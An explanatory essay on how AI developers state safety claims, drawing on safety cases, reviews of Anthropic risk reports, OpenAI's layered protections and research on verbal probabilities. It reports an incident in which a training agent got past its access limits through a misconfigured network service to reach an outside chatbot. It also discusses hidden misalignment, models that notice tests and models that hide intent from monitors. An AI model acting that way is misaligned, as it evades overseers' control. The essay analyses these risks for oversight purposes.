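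- Claim: when the reactor has to shut down, its protection fails no more than once in ten million times.
- Argument: the software fails at most once in 10,000 times and the separate system at most once in 1,000. The two fail independently, so the designers can multiply these rates.
- Evidence: the software passed all of 30,000 simulated shutdowns, and the separate system passed all of 3,000.
- Assumptions: the two systems share no sensor or power supply, and the simulated shutdowns resemble real ones.

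Because the parts are separate, a critic can point to the one that fails. An inspector who finds that both systems draw power from the same cable can accept every test result and still reject the claim.

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Until then, government inspectors had mainly checked whether operators followed detailed rules. In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring operators to identify the major hazards on each platform themselves and show that they had controlled them. Nuclear plants already worked in a similar way, and Britain's railways and armed forces also came to use safety cases.

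Safety cases suit a new technology for which nobody has yet written detailed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to write and share them, and to consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the phrase "acceptably safe", which assumes the threshold view, but the claim at the top of a safety case could equally be a number or a list of errors the system can survive.

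### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe soon after it refuelled in mid-air. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. He thought a careful one would have revealed the danger. The people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still open. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming such documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong.

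Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that having to show that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She proposed that engineers instead start from the accidents they want to prevent and work out how the system could cause each one.

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on an AI agent, and three give worrying results. A team that has to argue that the agent is safe can write at length about the other 17 without saying anything false, while a team that has to explain how the agent might cause harm will begin with the three. Navaie similarly says AI researchers should examine each safety claim as though it were false and accept it only if it survives severe tests.

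The value of an independent review depends on the reviewer's access, time and freedom to publish. Defenders of safety cases say such a review can catch what the writers overlooked. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly.

Reviews of AI developers vary a lot in these respects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic then redacted most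 of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing, although they still can't check it.

A reviewer also has to say which version of a report the review covers. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately and recorded how its two reviews differed. OpenAI is trying a closer arrangement with assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who will work on the company's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

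Another reply to Leveson is that authors can record their doubts. Some safety engineers list "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail, and note whether anyone has answered each one. Writing the list makes them search for contrary evidence. A list alone isn't enough, since anyone could see the Nimrod's open hazards. Someone also has to decide beforehand which open doubts should stop the system from being used. Alignment researchers are still some way from this. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot study admitted to some remaining risk or uncertainty, but in a separate audit of eight papers Navaie found almost no structured lists of uncertainties or figures for the remaining risk.

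Authors can also state how confident they are in each step. Suppose an argument has ten steps that must all be right, and its authors are 95% sure of each. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reader who saw the steps stated confidently, without these figures, would probably guess much higher.

These replies answer a good part of Leveson's criticism, but only if the developer has looked for hazards before arguing that the system is safe, and Leveson is right about safety cases that replace that search. A safety case that follows a serious search is useful because it shows what the developer did about each hazard.

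### Anthropic's "low" and METR's doubts

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of the company's risk reports published in October 2025, concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of AI models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. This conclusion expresses the degree view in words instead of numbers. Someone who held the limit view would take the acknowledgement of any risk as an admission that the models weren't safe.

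METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes another wording of the same conclusion, that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. "Significant" sets a threshold, as it did when Justice Stevens interpreted "safe" in the benzene case. If a later model carried ten times the risk, Anthropic might still be able to say the risk wasn't significant, but it would have trouble calling it very low.

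In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The ratings show that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. A reader would also need to check that the two ratings cover the same harm, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February called the corresponding danger "sabotage".

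Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases the rating on an argument with eight main claims, stated in graded words. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The claim about mitigation belongs to the robustness view because it concerns what would happen if an earlier claim were wrong.

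Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four claims that are each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This can be legitimate if the evidence for each claim is independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model has hidden misalignment, and one line of evidence would reduce the chance to 20%. Four such independent lines would reduce it to about 0.4%. But if all four relied on the same assumption, such as that the model doesn't know when it is being tested, the chance could stay close to 20%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

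Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, mostly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

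If Anthropic's models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating might not apply to the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted the degree of risk but doubted much of what the robustness view requires. The word "confidently" shows that their complaint was about the strength of the evidence, although "ruling out" may sound like the limit view.

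METR separated the rating from the argument in other reviews too. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR also thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low. A reader who sees only the rating therefore misses a reason to worry about the next model.

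### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI takes the threshold view in its *Preparedness Framework*. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches the framework's "High" level of dangerous capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". "Minimized" alone would mean as low as possible, but "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop earlier, at a point its leaders choose.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes safety cases as arguments "about risk", much as Haddon-Cave wanted, and treats them as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex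 behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is something like the limit view applied to safety cases, with the rigorous safety case as an ideal to approach.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, makes safety cases part of how the company handles a model from training to release. Most of its wording assumes the robustness view. Under the heading "defense in depth", it describes four layers of protection: the model's alignment, limits on what it can reach, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment alone, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and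 again before release, which adds a threshold at each stage.

An incident on 20 September 2026 tested the layers. An agent in training got past the limits on its access and sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network, the service that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the central system that sends these orders breaks down, the output of frontier research models also stops.

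Those times are a useful measure of robustness because they show how much a model could do after one layer had failed, but they don't show whether the layers are independent. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. A model misaligned enough to hide its intentions would therefore both get past the alignment layer and weaken the monitoring. OpenAI's safety cases will have to address this possibility to support the claim that one layer protects against the failure of another.

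### What readers take "low" to mean

In 1951 American intelligence officers warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union and its allies would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. An official who had read the warning told Kent he had taken it to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

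The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to prevent such confusion by assigning probabilities to its terms. In its reports "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "unlikely" means one below 33% and "very unlikely" one below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested this system in 2009. They gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, lower for "very likely" and higher for "very unlikely". Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions made little difference.

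Putting the numerical range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", moved people's answers closer to the intended range and made them differ less from each other, although many still fell outside it. In 2014 Budescu and other colleagues reported the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. An AI developer who defines "low" in a separate section of a long report should therefore expect many readers to ignore the definition.

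Words convey very small probabilities even less accurately. In a 2004 British study, patients on cholesterol-lowering drugs read about a side effect, inflammation of the pancreas, that affects about 0.04% of users. Those who read that it was "rare" put their own chance of getting it at 18% on average, while those who saw the figure said 2.1%, which is still about 50 times too high. Similar misreadings would make a tiny risk from AI sound worse than it is, so developers have a selfish reason to add numbers.

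The same vagueness affects Anthropic's argument. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 70%, the chance that hidden misalignment exists and that nobody would stop the harm is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another reader who takes the same phrases to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, which is 15 times as high.

Khlaaf shows how a developer could define a likelihood word by a numerical range. In the example, Khlaaf rates the likelihood of a language model producing biased text as "occasional", which means between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Even a range that wide prevents many misreadings. The IPCC's words would be too coarse for catastrophes, because "very unlikely" covers both 9% and one in a billion. A scale for catastrophic risk from AI needs most of its steps below 1%.

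### Rewriting "this model is safe"

A developer can make the claim "this model is safe" testable by adding one part to it at a time. The model, pharmacy and figures in this example are invented.

1. Name the system and version. "Larch 2.3 with dose filter 4 is safe." The filter is a second program that checks the model's answers, and without it the pharmacy would have a different system.
2. Name the use. The system answers adult customers' questions, in English, about their own prescriptions. The developer now makes no claim about children's doses.
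3. Name the harm. "It will not tell a customer to take more than the maximum dose on the leaflet." This is more specific, but it is still absolute, and no feasible amount of testing could establish it.
4. Give a bound. It will do so in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations.
5. Give the period. The claim runs from January to June 2027, when the pharmacy expects 200,000 conversations. At the bound, about 20 customers would get a dangerous answer.
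6. Give the evidence and the confidence it supports. Pharmacists checked the system's answers in 30,000 real conversations from autumn 2026, chosen at random, and found no dangerous dose. By the rule of three, that supports a bound of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.
7. State the assumptions and any contrary evidence. The bound assumes that customers aren't trying to trick the model. Testers who did try succeeded in three of 200 attempts.
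8. Say what would make the developer withdraw the claim.

The result is much longer than the original:

> This claim covers Larch 2.3 with dose filter 4 when it answers adult customers' questions in English about their own prescriptions. From January to June 2027, it will recommend more than the leaflet's maximum dose in fewer than one in 10,000 of these conversations (95% confidence). Pharmacists checked 30,000 randomly chosen conversations from autumn 2026 and found no such answer. We assume that they missed none, that new conversations will be similar and that customers will not try to trick the model. Testers who tried to trick it succeeded in three of 200 attempts. We will withdraw this claim if we change the model or the filter, or if pharmacists confirm four dangerous answers in the first 10,000 conversations.

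Four dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations is a reasonable trigger for withdrawing the claim because, if the true rate were one in 10,000, four or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The pharmacy might well switch the system off after the first one, but that would be a decision about what risk to accept, whereas withdrawing the claim means admitting that the bound is probably wrong.

A change to any one part changes what the developer is claiming or what the evidence supports:

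| Part | Changed to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Larch 2.4 | The 30,000 conversations no longer support the bound, unless the developer shows that the update didn't affect answers about doses |
| Use | 5% of conversations in Polish | Nobody has tested these, so up to one conversation in 20 could go wrong |
| Harm | Any incorrect advice about a medicine | If the pharmacists also noted 60 incorrect answers, the observed rate is one in 500 and the claim is false |
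| Period | Five years | At the same rate of use, the bound allows about 200 dangerous answers instead of 20 |
| Assumption | Pharmacists notice only half of the dangerous answers | The bound rises to one in 5,000 |
| Confidence | 99% | The bound rises to about one in 6,500 |

Even the long version doesn't include a claim that the risk is acceptable. To add "and this is safe enough", the developer would have to name the standard and who set it.

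Khlaaf thinks developers of general-purpose models skip the second step more often than any other. Engineers who build driverless cars specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car should work properly, such as dry motorways in daylight. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, nobody can evaluate a general model's safety, because it has too many possible uses. A developer can still make several claims about the same model, each for one use, and admit that it has none to make about other uses.

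For a catastrophe there will be no 30,000 conversations to count, so the developer has to give a rating instead of a tested bound. The other parts stay the same. Here is another invented example:

> We judge the chance that Larch 5 escapes our control from August to December 2027, while used only by our own staff, to be low (between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000). This is the judgement of twelve assessors, not a measurement, and their individual estimates ranged from one in 50,000 to one in 200. The rating depends mainly on the model's inability to complete our simulated break-in. We will withdraw the rating the first time a version of the model completes the break-in.

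The third sentence states that the low rating depends on limited ability, which METR's reviewers had to work out for themselves about Anthropic's models. If the developer could instead write that the rating depends mainly on barriers that had stopped 500 break-in attempts by a more capable model, the range might be the same, but the claim would be more likely to still hold after the next upgrade.

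### Where an absolute claim belongs

Developers can still use the word "never" in rules. A swimming pool can have the rule "never dive into the shallow end", and a developer can likewise train a model never to help anyone make nerve gas. Such a rule is easy to teach and leaves no room to argue for an exception on the spot. But it isn't a prediction that everyone will follow it, and the pool's managers can keep their rule while reporting that two people broke it last summer. A developer who goes from saying "the model must never do this" to saying "the model never does this" is making a factual claim, which needs evidence.

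A rule can also look more absolute than it is. OpenAI's promise about highly capable models allows no exceptions, but whether OpenAI has kept it depends on how the company interprets the word "sufficiently".

Absolute claims are also appropriate when someone has proved how a component behaves, or when its construction rules something out, as long as the claim specifies which route is closed. In OpenAI's September incident, someone who had blocked the agent's web access could truthfully have said that it couldn't open a website, but the agent would still have reached an outside chatbot by another route. "The agent can't reach the internet" is a broader claim because it covers every route, including those nobody has thought of.

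A company can also adopt an absolute goal, as Sweden did for road deaths, provided it reports how far it is from meeting that goal. It can honestly say, "We aim for no dangerous dose advice, and last year we recorded 14 cases." If it puts only the first half on its website, many customers will take it as a description of the product.

You can tell these uses apart by asking what a single failure would show. If someone breaks a rule, the rule still applies. If a company misses its goal, it has more work to do. But if a component does what its maker said it couldn't do, the maker's claim was false.

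### The argument over publishing numbers

The space shuttle program is a well-known example of how unreliable risk figures can be. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about one in 100, while managers said about one in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, including Challenger, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

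Opponents of publishing numbers can point out that the managers' figure was a wish, though it sounded scientific. An AI company would face similar pressure to choose a comforting figure, which outsiders would find hard to disprove. Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware because parts wear out at random, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. Khlaaf therefore considers it infeasible to measure software's safety as though its failures were random, and thinks the attempt distracts people from finding the mistakes. People may also quote a number without its conditions, so that "one in 10,000 for English-speaking adults who aren't trying to trick it" becomes "one in 10,000".

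A failure rate for a stated use can still make sense for software, as it did for the pharmacy. A design mistake causes a failure every time a triggering input arrives, but those inputs arrive more or less at random. The objection about software is stronger where nobody knows what the inputs will be, or where an attacker chooses them.

The shuttle also shows why safety claims should include numbers. Feynman pointed out that if the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. This was plainly absurd, and Feynman could show it in one sentence because the managers had given a figure. If the managers and the engineers had both called the risk "low", they might never have discovered that they disagreed by a factor of 1,000.

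Numbers also let people check a developer's estimates over time. If a company gives each of 200 ordinary harms a 1% chance of happening within a year, about two should happen. If 15 do, people should trust its next estimate less. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, but a company that is badly wrong about leaked data and dangerous doses gives people reason to doubt its figures for worse harms.

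The case for publishing is therefore stronger, provided that developers give a range, put it next to the word it explains, and say whether it comes from counting or from judgement. Even if the honest range runs from one in a million to one in ten, they should publish it, because it shows the public how little anyone knows. But a developer who admits to a risk of 1% will look worse than a competitor who says only "low", even if the competitor's model is more dangerous. No developer has much reason to go first, so governments would probably have to require them all to use the same scale.
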